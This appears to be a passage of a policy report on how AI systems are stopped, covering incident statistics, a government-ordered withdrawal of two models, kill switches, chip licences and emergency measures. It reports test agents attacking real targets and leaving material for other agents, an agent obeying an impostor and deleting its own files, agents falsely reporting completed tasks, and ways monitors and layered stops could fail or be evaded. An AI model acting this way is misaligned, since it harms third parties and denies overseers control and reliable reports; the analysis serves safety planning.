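The Hugging Face incident is a single case from a developer's own test. Perez looked for a more general pattern in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI systems. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify about 1,400 incidents under rules he had fixed beforehand, recording what, if anything, had stopped each system and whether a stop would have been feasible. Excluding incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213. In 972 of these, or about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system.

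### Who stops AI systems, and what is missing when nobody does

Institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58 and courts in 41, and a platform or cloud provider cut the system off in 34. For example, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it produced racist posts, and California suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021. Only 32 stops came from a technical cut-off inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch.

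Perez classified no incident as impossible to stop in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In another 506, nobody had the legal or institutional authority to stop it. American courts, for example, used the COMPAS software for years to predict who would reoffend, although researchers had documented its racial skew, and no institution existed to review or suspend it. In the remaining 126, the necessary technology was missing. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras could not distinguish from the bright sky, and no system then available would have recognised the danger in time.

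Authority was the missing element in 92 per cent of cases of economic harm and 83 per cent of cases of informational harm, such as deepfakes, but in only 20 per cent of cases of physical harm. The system's degree of autonomy also mattered. The numbers of stops and unused stops in the table were calculated for this report from the percentages and totals that Perez reports.

| | Not agentic | Assists a human decision | Agentic |
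|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |
| Stopped | 155 (18%) | 48 (23%) | 38 (32%) |
| Stop available but not used | 190 | 103 | 47 |
| Authority missing | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| Technology missing | 71 | 25 | 30 |

In 47 of the agentic incidents Perez counts, the means to stop the system existed but nobody used them, so better switches would not have helped. His conclusion that agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity for a stop holds only for the 35 agentic incidents in which something was missing. He also defines "agentic" more broadly than usual, to include driverless cars and patrolling robots. Only six of the 30 cases of missing technology involved software agents.

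Stops were more common for more autonomous systems, and the pattern held when Perez controlled for the type of harm. He does not know whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. Another possible reason is that driverless cars often need a permit, which an agency can suspend. If that is the reason, the pattern may not extend to software agents, which usually need no permit.

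Perez's data contain only two examples of a system resisting a stop. A Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept bringing up a political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is good evidence of an agent protecting itself from shutdown. But the data end in May 2026, before the Hugging Face incident.

The 80 per cent figure does not show how often people fail to stop harmful AI in general, because the database collects incidents that became public and so probably misses many stops that worked early and quietly. The incidents were also difficult to code. The two models agreed in 80 per cent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five.

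The definition of a stop is hard to apply consistently. Perez's rules exclude withdrawing a system after the harm is complete, so he recorded no stop when a shopping mall took its security robots out of service days after one hit a child. Yet he counted Uber's suspension of its driverless tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian.

The finding that authority is usually what's missing depends heavily on another convention. Perez classified harms from AI-generated content on platforms as legal gaps, although he recorded that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. Someone who considered the lack of reliable screening the main obstacle would classify many of these cases as technical gaps instead. The finding that institutions do most of the stopping is more robust, because stops by institutions outnumber those by built-in cut-offs by 209 to 32.

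### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest case of a company withdrawing a frontier model came in June 2026, just after the period Perez's data cover. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the problem to the US Treasury secretary, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

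Accounts of the next day conflict. In *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026), a source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat it did not explain. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Digital Today relays a Politico report that officials first asked for a voluntary withdrawal within 24 hours. The 90-minute deadline may therefore have come at the end of a negotiation.

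The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., less than five hours later. The technical work may have taken less time than that, because Anthropic's executives were also arguing with officials that day.

The order barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the models without government approval, but it did not require the company to switch them off. US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export even inside the country, so the ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

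Anthropic had carried out a much narrower stop shortly before. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked Anthropic to cut off one telecommunications firm's access to Mythos, and that the company did so quickly. Anthropic knew which customer to block, but a developer that wants to exclude a whole group in an emergency has to collect the information that identifies its members beforehand. For nationality, that would mean checking the identity documents of hundreds of millions of people.

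On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to what its letter called "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. McCann (2026) puts the suspension at 19 days, so restoring the models took more than 90 times as long as withdrawing them.

Anthropic spent part of that time training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the model. Anthropic reports that in over 99 per cent of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found, but that harmless programming requests are also blocked more often than before. Users therefore got back a somewhat less useful model.

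The two sides still disagree about whether the evidence justified the order. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

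The government never published a specific finding. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none had reached Mythos's level. Another source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had dismissed the problem when it should have fixed it or paused access. That criticism is about the company's attitude and does not rebut its test results, but Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. On the published evidence, the reported bypass looks too minor to have justified a worldwide withdrawal. The worry that someone would find a more serious one was still reasonable, since Anthropic itself says that no developer can currently rule this out.

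The episode shows that a developer hosting its own model can cut off a huge number of users in one evening, even if it thinks the order to do so is wrong. Any agent that calls the model for each step also stops, unless its software can switch to another model.

The Fable and Mythos case provides little evidence about how to stop a system that resists. Nobody alleged that either model was acting on its own; the government was worried about what people might do with them. No copy was known to be running beyond the reach of Anthropic and its cloud partners, so nobody had to track one down. The only resistance came from the company, and the order's threat of criminal and civil penalties overcame it, but such a threat would not stop a hidden copy of a model.

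### The cost of stopping

Withdrawing Fable was technically easy but hard on the people who depended on it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the blackout "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers and other early users. Anthropic was also preparing to go public while competing with OpenAI and Google. A company in that position has a strong financial reason to ask for more evidence before it stops a model, and $T_{\text{decide}}$ grows while it waits.

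The withdrawal also had a downside for safety. Cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers were using Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses before attackers found them, and they lost access for two weeks. The government sensibly restored access for some of these organisations first, but a faster plan would have exempted them from the start.

Users may oppose a stop for reasons that have little to do with work. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, including some who had come to treat the older model as a friend, and within about a day OpenAI promised to bring it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and users protested again. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing the model each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that share amounted to hundreds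 of thousands of people.

By then several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides, but these allegations evidently did not persuade the model's most attached users to give it up. OpenAI presented the retirement as an ordinary product change, so the protests are only a rough guide to how people would react to an emergency stop.

Stopping a deployed system is much less controversial when there is a good replacement. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It began reversing the update three days later and finished in about a day. Few users objected, because many had complained about the update and the previous version was still available.

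McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, argues that businesses that depend on one model need a plan for losing it. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and processes them with an AI system, and its remaining staff can process 300 a day by hand. A 19-day suspension, as long as Fable's, would leave a backlog of 13,300 claims. If the restored system could process 1,200 claims a day while 1,000 new ones arrived, clearing the backlog would take about 67 more days.

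| Fallback during the suspension | Claims handled per day | Backlog after 19 days | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 19,000 | 95 days |
| Remaining staff | 300 | 13,300 | 66.5 days |
| Another supplier's model | 900 | 1,900 | 9.5 days |

Another supplier's model is by far the best fallback here, unless the stop covers that model too. The two models might share a fault, or a government might suspend every model above a certain level of ability. The insurer would then have to rely on its remaining staff. Such a wide stop would probably be more disruptive than the June withdrawal, when customers could still use Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors.

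### Harm that nobody noticed in time

An operator can weigh the consequences of stopping a system only once it knows that something is wrong. AISI, the British government's testing body, learned this in July 2026 while testing how well seven models could attack a simulated computer network. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took actions outside the test that were aimed at real people and organisations.

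Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Those 17 occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but admits that several came close to doing so.

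The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team received an alert on the morning of 28 July. Staff began checking within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. Detection took nearly all the time, as it had at OpenAI earlier that month. The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through a network that people use to hide where their traffic comes from. AISI had no dedicated live monitoring of the test, so an agent that used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

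Even an immediate alert would have come too late to prevent some harmful actions, because the agents could reach outside systems from the moment they started ($T_{\text{reach}}$ was close to zero). A monitor would have had to block each harmful action before it happened. As at OpenAI, the agents also left behind material that outlasted their runs. One agent posted messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what was left.

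A monitor that reads a model's reasoning might not catch such behaviour either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A monitor that accepted the model's explanation would treat the attack as a harmless exercise. Other developers' models gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

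Anthropic was also late to discover cases of its own. After learning that a misconfigured test had connected Claude to the open internet, it searched its old transcripts for similar events. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic says the search found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious.

In October, Anthropic disclosed milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required payment or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

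Small actions like these are hard to catch automatically. Submitting one form uses little computing power and costs almost nothing, so it would not trip a circuit breaker that tracks spending or the number of instances.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier the company has built to detect when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so the stop doesn't have to wait for a human decision. This design would suit an event like the one at OpenAI. It would be less useful against an agent that had permission to browse and submitted a form it should not have,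 because its internet access would be expected.

### Stopping for an impostor

An agent that stops too readily creates a different problem. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave several agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. One researcher adopted the display name of the owner of an agent called Ash. Ash detected that the account number was different and refused to obey.

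The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation from there and accepted the impostor as its owner. When ordered to shut down, it agreed, though the paper is inconsistent about whether it did so or only began preparing to. It also deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the impostor administrative access. For a business, the deletion would probably be worse than the shutdown, since restarting the agent would not restore the files.

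False stop orders can also spread. Another researcher persuaded Ash to follow rules in a document the researcher could edit, and later added a "security test day" on which Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down. Ash emailed one of them a manipulative message. If many companies' agents accepted such messages from one another, an attacker could stop a whole supply chain by deceiving one agent.

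These are single examples from a deliberately hostile exercise, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often. *ShutdownMod*'s tests with false stop requests give a better idea of the frequency. In those tests, the models ranged from ignoring every false request to obeying most of them. In Ash's case, the result depended on the channel the order came through.

The same experiment shows why operators shouldn't rely on an agent to confirm that it has stopped. During a dispute with one researcher, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it would no longer respond, but it had no way to halt its own processing and replied whenever someone new addressed it. In several other cases, agents reported completing a task when the state of their machines showed that they hadn't.

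Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on services without a stable identifier. A more general remedy is to authenticate orders cryptographically. The owner can also stop the agent without asking it. Each agent in the study ran on its own rented virtual machine, which its owner could switch off through the hosting service. An impostor would need the owner's login as well as the owner's name to do the same.

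## Engineering studies: where a stop can be applied and what it would reach

An order to stop has to reach somebody who can carry it out, and that person often doesn't work for the developer. Feldgoise and colleagues call such people "intervention owners". Each intervention level has its own owners, who can make narrow or broad stops. On a network, the owner can block one address or disconnect thousands. In a data centre, the owner can disconnect one chip or the whole site.

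Whoever orders a stop therefore has to find out where the activity comes from, pick the least disruptive measure that would end it, contact whoever is responsible for that measure, and arrange for someone to check that it worked. Someone who does this for the first time during an emergency will lose hours.

### The developer and the company using the agent

A developer that still hosts the model can stop it faster and more precisely than anyone else. If it has built the necessary software, it can end particular instances, cap a customer's requests or close an account within minutes. OpenAI took ten days to stop every copy of its model after the Hugging Face attack, and is now building a tool to halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task.

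According to OpenAI's technical report, its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page them at any hour. Under the 30-minute pause rule, OpenAI then expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A severe event that the software catches could therefore continue for about an hour, plus the time it takes to carry out the pause.

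OpenAI also plans to terminate evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond quickly. According to Axios, it eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". With either measure, a run could stop without anyone deciding to stop it. Under the new rule, the staff on call on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the run continue. They might still have found one, since the purpose of the test was hacking.

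The rule could be burdensome if false alarms are common. Suppose that monitors check 50,000 runs a day and wrongly raise a severe alert for one run in 1,000. Staff would have to clear 50 false alarms a day, which would take 25 hours of work if each took the full half-hour. A small team would either pause a lot of harmless research or get used to dismissing alerts quickly.

OpenAI claims this monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, which is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the company made the claim after studying the attack, and the next event may look different. Monitors miss some misconduct, so a company can't treat a lack of alerts as evidence that its agents are behaving.

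A company that uses someone else's model can stop its agents by cutting off their credentials. According to Axios, Agent Kill Switch, a product from the software company MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or everything in the customer's account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt stays in effect even if the agent tries to evade it.

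That can only be true of credentials the company knows about. Colgan and colleagues list unknown credentials, tokens and accounts as the main reason this kind of stop might fail. The agents in the July attack used credentials that belonged to Hugging Face's users, so OpenAI could not have cancelled them by revoking the ones it had issued. Stops by the developer or the user are also useless against a copy of the model on a stranger's computer.

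### Data centres and networks

A data-centre operator can isolate a cluster, a group of machines that work together, by cutting its network links and leaving the power on. An agent on those machines can no longer reach anything outside, and investigators can still examine its memory and files. AISI did this during its July incident. However, isolation also interrupts every other job on the cluster.

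Suspending one customer's account is less disruptive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways of controlling AI through computing hardware and rated account suspension as ready to use, since cloud providers already do it routinely. The main weakness of suspension is that the customer can go to another provider, perhaps in a country with looser rules. It also has no effect on people who own their machines.

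Isolating one site may achieve little if the work runs across several. Large online services spread requests over many data centres, and their software automatically moves work to other sites when one fails. In a runaway event, this would restart the activity somewhere else. Responders would have to isolate all the sites at the same time or turn off the automatic transfer first. If the sites belong to different providers, each provider may see only a small and unremarkable part of the activity.

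Ansari describes a similar problem in training. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on machines spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet, so there is no central machine to switch off. Copies of a finished model are even harder to stop this way, because each can run without connecting to the others.

Providers already keep billing records that could help locate a runaway system. These show how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves between them. In tests with cooperative users, software identified AI training from such measurements with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on users who disguise their work. The software also wouldn't distinguish a runaway agent from a customer's well-behaved one, since both are running a model.

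*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes that authorities use computing capacity to decide which data centres to monitor. Controls at those sites could include chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips. A capacity threshold is sensible for training, but it could miss many of the smaller sites where a runaway system might operate.

Network companies can intervene without the data centre's help. Blocking one address takes little effort and affects few other people, but the agent may have other addresses. Cutting off a whole site is much harder. Colgan and colleagues point out that responders would have to reach many private companies, and a single overlooked connection could keep the site online. Even after a successful block, the instances would keep running. A block would not stop an agent from damaging equipment in the same building,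 and it might lock out engineers who could have stopped the agent remotely.

Restarting requires as much care as stopping. Cluster management software often restarts any job that ends unexpectedly, so staff have to remove a harmful job from the queue as well as end it. They also need to search storage for anything other agents could reuse. They can then reconnect a few machines and watch them before restoring the rest.

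### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues set out six responses in order of escalation: monitoring, voluntary disconnection, shutting down the model, shutting down the facility, forcing network companies to disconnect it, and cutting the power. They put cutting the power last because it is the least precise and the most costly. They expect officials to want it mainly when a moderately dangerous system is running at a known site and nobody is able or willing to stop the software.

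In one example of an agent that the developer can't shut down, the agent gains access to several hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It extracts payments that it describes as consulting fees, gives its own operator false logs, and creates more credentials for itself, so no one has a complete list of them.

Even if a utility cuts power to the right address, the data centre may keep running. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and continued on backup power. Batteries take over immediately, and generators can then run for as long as they have fuel. Someone inside has to turn these off too. That would normally be the operator, but the utility may have been called because the operator refused to act or was absent. Disconnecting the site from the grid therefore adds little unless somebody else can get into the building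 and knows how to shut down the generators.

A successful power cut stops every instance at the site, but it also stops every other customer's work there before that work can reach a safe state. The cut does not affect copies elsewhere.

### Chips that need permission to run

All of these stops require responders to find the machines first. Some researchers want to avoid this problem with chips that need regular permission to keep working. CNAS (2024), a security think tank in Washington, proposed "operating licences" for the specialised AI chips in data centres. A security module on each chip would let it run only while it had a valid licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. CNAS mainly wanted to stop people from using chips obtained in breach of export controls, but withholding a licence would also halt a runaway system.

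*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design in which each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Every block would go through the following steps.

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the chip can't do useful work.
2. The block generates a long random number, called a nonce, for this one request.
3. The chip's owner sends the nonce to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
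4. If the authoriser approves, it signs the nonce with a secret key. The signed nonce is the licence.
5. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance by a set amount.
6. Each operation the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its small part of the chip's essential work, such as routing data, and the chip no longer produces usable results.

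The chip holds a public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one, so extracting the key wouldn't let anyone forge a licence. Each request has a new nonce, so nobody can reuse an old licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add only about 0.5 per cent to the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

The design relies on withholding permission because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that is offline in an unknown place. This makes the stop slow. If licences last 24 hours and chips renew them at different times, half the chips will still be running 12 hours after the authoriser stops issuing licences. In the freight company example, copies reach a supplier's machines at noon. To stop every chip by then, the authoriser would have had to stop renewing licences at noon the day before, 12 hours before the fault occurred.

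Shorter licences would stop chips sooner but make data centres more vulnerable to network failures. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that chips could require a message every minute. A chip would then stop almost immediately without one, but a two-minute network failure could halt every AI data centre that depended on the signal. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, which would give operators time to restore a broken connection or deliver licences on a storage device, but would also give a runaway system the same number of days to continue.

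A licence also applies to a chip, regardless of which model is running on it. If the authoriser knows which chips a runaway system is using, it can refuse to license those and keep licensing the others. Otherwise it has to stop a whole group of chips, along with all the legitimate work on them.

Some of these controls are much closer to working than others. The table gives some of Ansari's ratings, each based on the most advanced version of the mechanism in the published literature.

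| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud provider suspends a customer | Deployable now |
| Inspectors visit data centres | Deployable now |
| Software checks where a chip is | Near-term |
| Chip counts its own operations securely | Needs research and development |
| Off-switch built into the chip | Needs research and development |
| Several parties must approve a training run | Speculative |

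The mechanisms ready for use mostly let authorities monitor a data centre or refuse a customer. None would stop a chip in an unknown location. Ansari also notes that most hardware proposals target training, and that nobody had yet produced a comprehensive framework for controlling models once they are running, which is when most runaway events would occur.

*Beyond Training* (2026) tries to fill this gap with twenty controls on running models. One is rate limiting, which restricts how much a user can get from a model in a given time. Twelve of the controls have a close counterpart in Ansari's list. Nine of those twelve work in parallel with their hardware counterparts, so a developer could use the software version now. The other three build on hardware controls, so they can't be more mature than the chips they depend on.

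### Old chips, tampering and stolen keys

Chips already in use are the biggest practical obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to reach users. Even if firms started now, the controls would not be widespread until sometime between 2032 and 2034.

Old chips would also keep working without a licence. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year (a rate chosen for illustration), every new chip has an off-switch and no old chip wears out. After three years, seven-eighths of the stock can be switched off. But the remaining eighth is as large as the entire stock was at the start, and more efficient software may get more out of it.

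A firmware update, which changes a chip's basic software, could add a simpler licence check to some existing chips, perhaps within a year. Petrie proposed this in earlier work as the quickest option, but it would leave a single point that a skilled attacker with physical access could target.

The thousands of blocks in the newer design are meant to remove that weakness, because an attacker has to defeat every block without damaging the chip. An attacker who succeeded at each block 99.9 per cent of the time would unlock fewer than one in 20,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, provided the attempts were independent. They would not be independent if all the blocks shared a design flaw, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs on one chip, including some that don't depend on the same cryptography.

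Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block may be too few once designers add protection against physical attacks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also treats strong tamper protection as an open problem, especially against governments. But Ansari argues the protection doesn't have to be perfect. For companies and criminal groups, it only has to make cheating more expensive than complying. A government with its own laboratories could defeat the protection on some chips, but altering thousands one at a time would be impractical, and inspectors could look for the damage. Secretly changing the design before production would be a more serious threat because it would affect every chip in the run.

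Physical tampering matters less in a runaway event than in a dispute between governments. An agent on rented machines can't open a chip unless it persuades someone to help, though it could still exploit a design flaw that software can trigger. Protection against tampering would matter more if people were deliberately running the system on their own hardware. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, so even a successful design might not stop a small group of copies.

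The authoriser's secret keys could be easier to attack than the chips. A thief could use them to issue unlimited licences. If someone destroyed every copy, all the chips would eventually stop for good. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, which protects against destruction but gives thieves more targets. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from one theft.

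Petrie also suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each licence. Suppose seven governments each hold one key. The number of signatures needed for a renewal determines how hard it is to steal control of the chips and how hard it is to stop them.

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Governments that must refuse to stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 7 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 |
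| 7 of 7 | 7 | 1 |

Requiring all seven governments' signatures to keep chips running makes theft very difficult and an emergency stop easy, but it also lets any one government shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Requiring only two signatures prevents one government from using that threat as blackmail, but a stop then needs six governments to agree. A majority rule looks like the most reasonable compromise, though four governments may not reach agreement within a day.

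Ansari expects political objections to be harder to overcome than technical ones. Remote disablement would give a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, power over infrastructure that other countries depend on. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that a misaligned AI could take over an off switch and use it against other AI systems. This would make the event worse if those systems included the defenders' monitoring tools.

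### Last resorts against a system that has spread worldwide

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three extreme measures the United States could take alone and at short notice if an AI system had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. It finds that none is likely to be reliable.

The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by a nuclear explosion in space, which can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer argues that it makes sense only if four conditions hold: the pulse disables enough equipment, enough weapons are available, the damage hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to respond, and no other country retaliates. All four are doubtful. Buildings weaken the pulse, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. By Vermeer's rough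 estimate, strongly affecting even a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. These would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, and the damage to power grids could cripple hospitals, communications and the defenders' own computers.

Vermeer thinks that if officials knew where the AI was running, they would do better to cut the power to those data centres. If they didn't know, they would have to cause vast damage without being sure of hitting the AI. It is hard to imagine a situation in which the pulse would be the best choice.

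The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to stop the copies from spreading and coordinating. But the internet is built to keep working when parts of it fail, and many of the organisations that run it are outside the United States. Vermeer thinks a temporary disruption might be feasible with enough cooperation, but a complete physical disconnection would not be. A capable AI might also find other routes. A shutdown would seriously disrupt industrial control systems, banks and emergency services. Even if it succeeded, it would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise the AI's removal without the internet.

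The third measure is to fight AI with more specialised AI. One version would spread through computers and use up the resources that the runaway system needs. Another, which Vermeer calls "hunter/killer" AI, would find and delete copies of the runaway system. This AI could have whole data centres to run on, while the runaway system would have to use whatever machines it could get. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other two measures, but highly speculative.

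A hunter has to break into computers and adapt to an opponent, much as the runaway system does. Restrictions tight enough to keep it under control might make it lose. Under looser ones, it might spread to machines its makers don't control and ignore their orders, which would itself be a runaway event.

Vermeer concludes that governments should focus on prevention and on planning with other countries, because coordinated local stops would probably work better than one country trying to act everywhere at once. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so the paper's pessimistic conclusions don't apply to them. Vermeer told Hall that local interventions could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

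### Severity levels and drills

Planning requires agreement about which events justify which stops. In RAND's report on emergency preparedness, Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write clear escalation protocols and practise them regularly. They also call for fast, flexible containment measures and warn that ordinary security tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, may not be enough.

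Gruetzemacher proposes three severity classes. In class 0, operators use automatic kill switches for accidents and targeted isolation for an AI that works against them. Class 1 allows emergency shutdowns of national networks and computing. In class 2, governments coordinate shutdowns across borders. Against an adversarial AI, they may also shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to avoid human extinction.

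The scale is useful because it ties each stop to the harm it might prevent. But it covers only potentially catastrophic events, and companies need finer distinctions for everyday incidents. OpenAI is drafting triggers for its own staff. They cover behaviour such as attempts to bypass a security boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, with a required response at each level of severity. OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve their return to service.

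A stop and a rule for using it may not be enough. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", because a company that shuts down its system loses money and falls behind its competitors. Gruetzemacher proposes making shutdowns less harmful, for instance by securing food and medicine supplies against a long loss of networks or power. Officials who expect manageable damage are more likely to order a stop in time.

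Drills can test both the decision to halt a system and the machinery for doing so. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss the options and recommend a response.

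An exercise like this can reveal disagreements and missing authority, but participants don't have to find a data centre's night manager or check that the generators have stopped. Companies also need drills in which staff stop real agents during a quiet period and time each step. Such a drill would have shown the freight company that its cloud provider took three hours to lock an account. In a good drill, staff would also count the instances still running afterwards, look for work left in an unsafe state, and restart the service. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies have no chance of making a kill switch system work.

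### Are layered stops enough?

There is a good case that several ordinary stops are enough for systems that a developer hosts. If the agent ignores an instruction to stop, the developer can end the instance. If that fails, the cloud provider can suspend the account, and the data-centre operator can disconnect the machines. If each of these three stops failed one time in ten, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in 1,000. The record so far supports this case. Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos in an evening, and AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert. In both cases, the people who gave the order knew where the model was running and controlled access to it.

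However, the failures may not be independent. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the early steps on their ladder might fail: the developer is unwilling to act, it is unable to act, its monitoring and credentials have been turned against it, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable AI could bring about all four by deceiving or pressuring the people responsible and falsifying what they see. In the example above, if one administrator account could disable all three stops, they would fail together as often as that account was stolen. Companies can reduce this risk by giving each stop separate credentials and a different owner, and by keeping at least one stop out of any agent's reach.

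None of the developer's stops reach copied weights. Hosts, network companies and power suppliers may still be able to act, but only after somebody finds the copy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks how far AI could proliferate before an off switch became infeasible, and suggests that the public release of one sufficiently dangerous model might be enough. Chip licences could eventually help, but for now nothing would automatically stop a hidden copy running on an old chip.

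Layered stops therefore deserve considerable trust for hosted systems with good monitoring, but much less for copied weights. The July agents made little effort to hide, so it is unknown how well layered stops would work against a hosted system that actively evades them. The table assumes somebody has already detected the event.

| Event | Stop most likely to work | Who can apply it | What could defeat it |
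|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty agent multiplies in one company's account | Automatic limit on instances, then suspension of the account | The company or its cloud provider | A login at another provider |
| Cascade among several companies' agents | Slowing or pausing the links between them | The companies, or a platform they share | Poorly coordinated limits |
| Customer misuses a hosted model | Blocking the account and its access to the model | The developer | A new account or another model |
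| Test agents reach outside systems | Ending all runs, isolating the machines and revoking credentials | The developer and the affected companies | Late detection, or material left for other agents |
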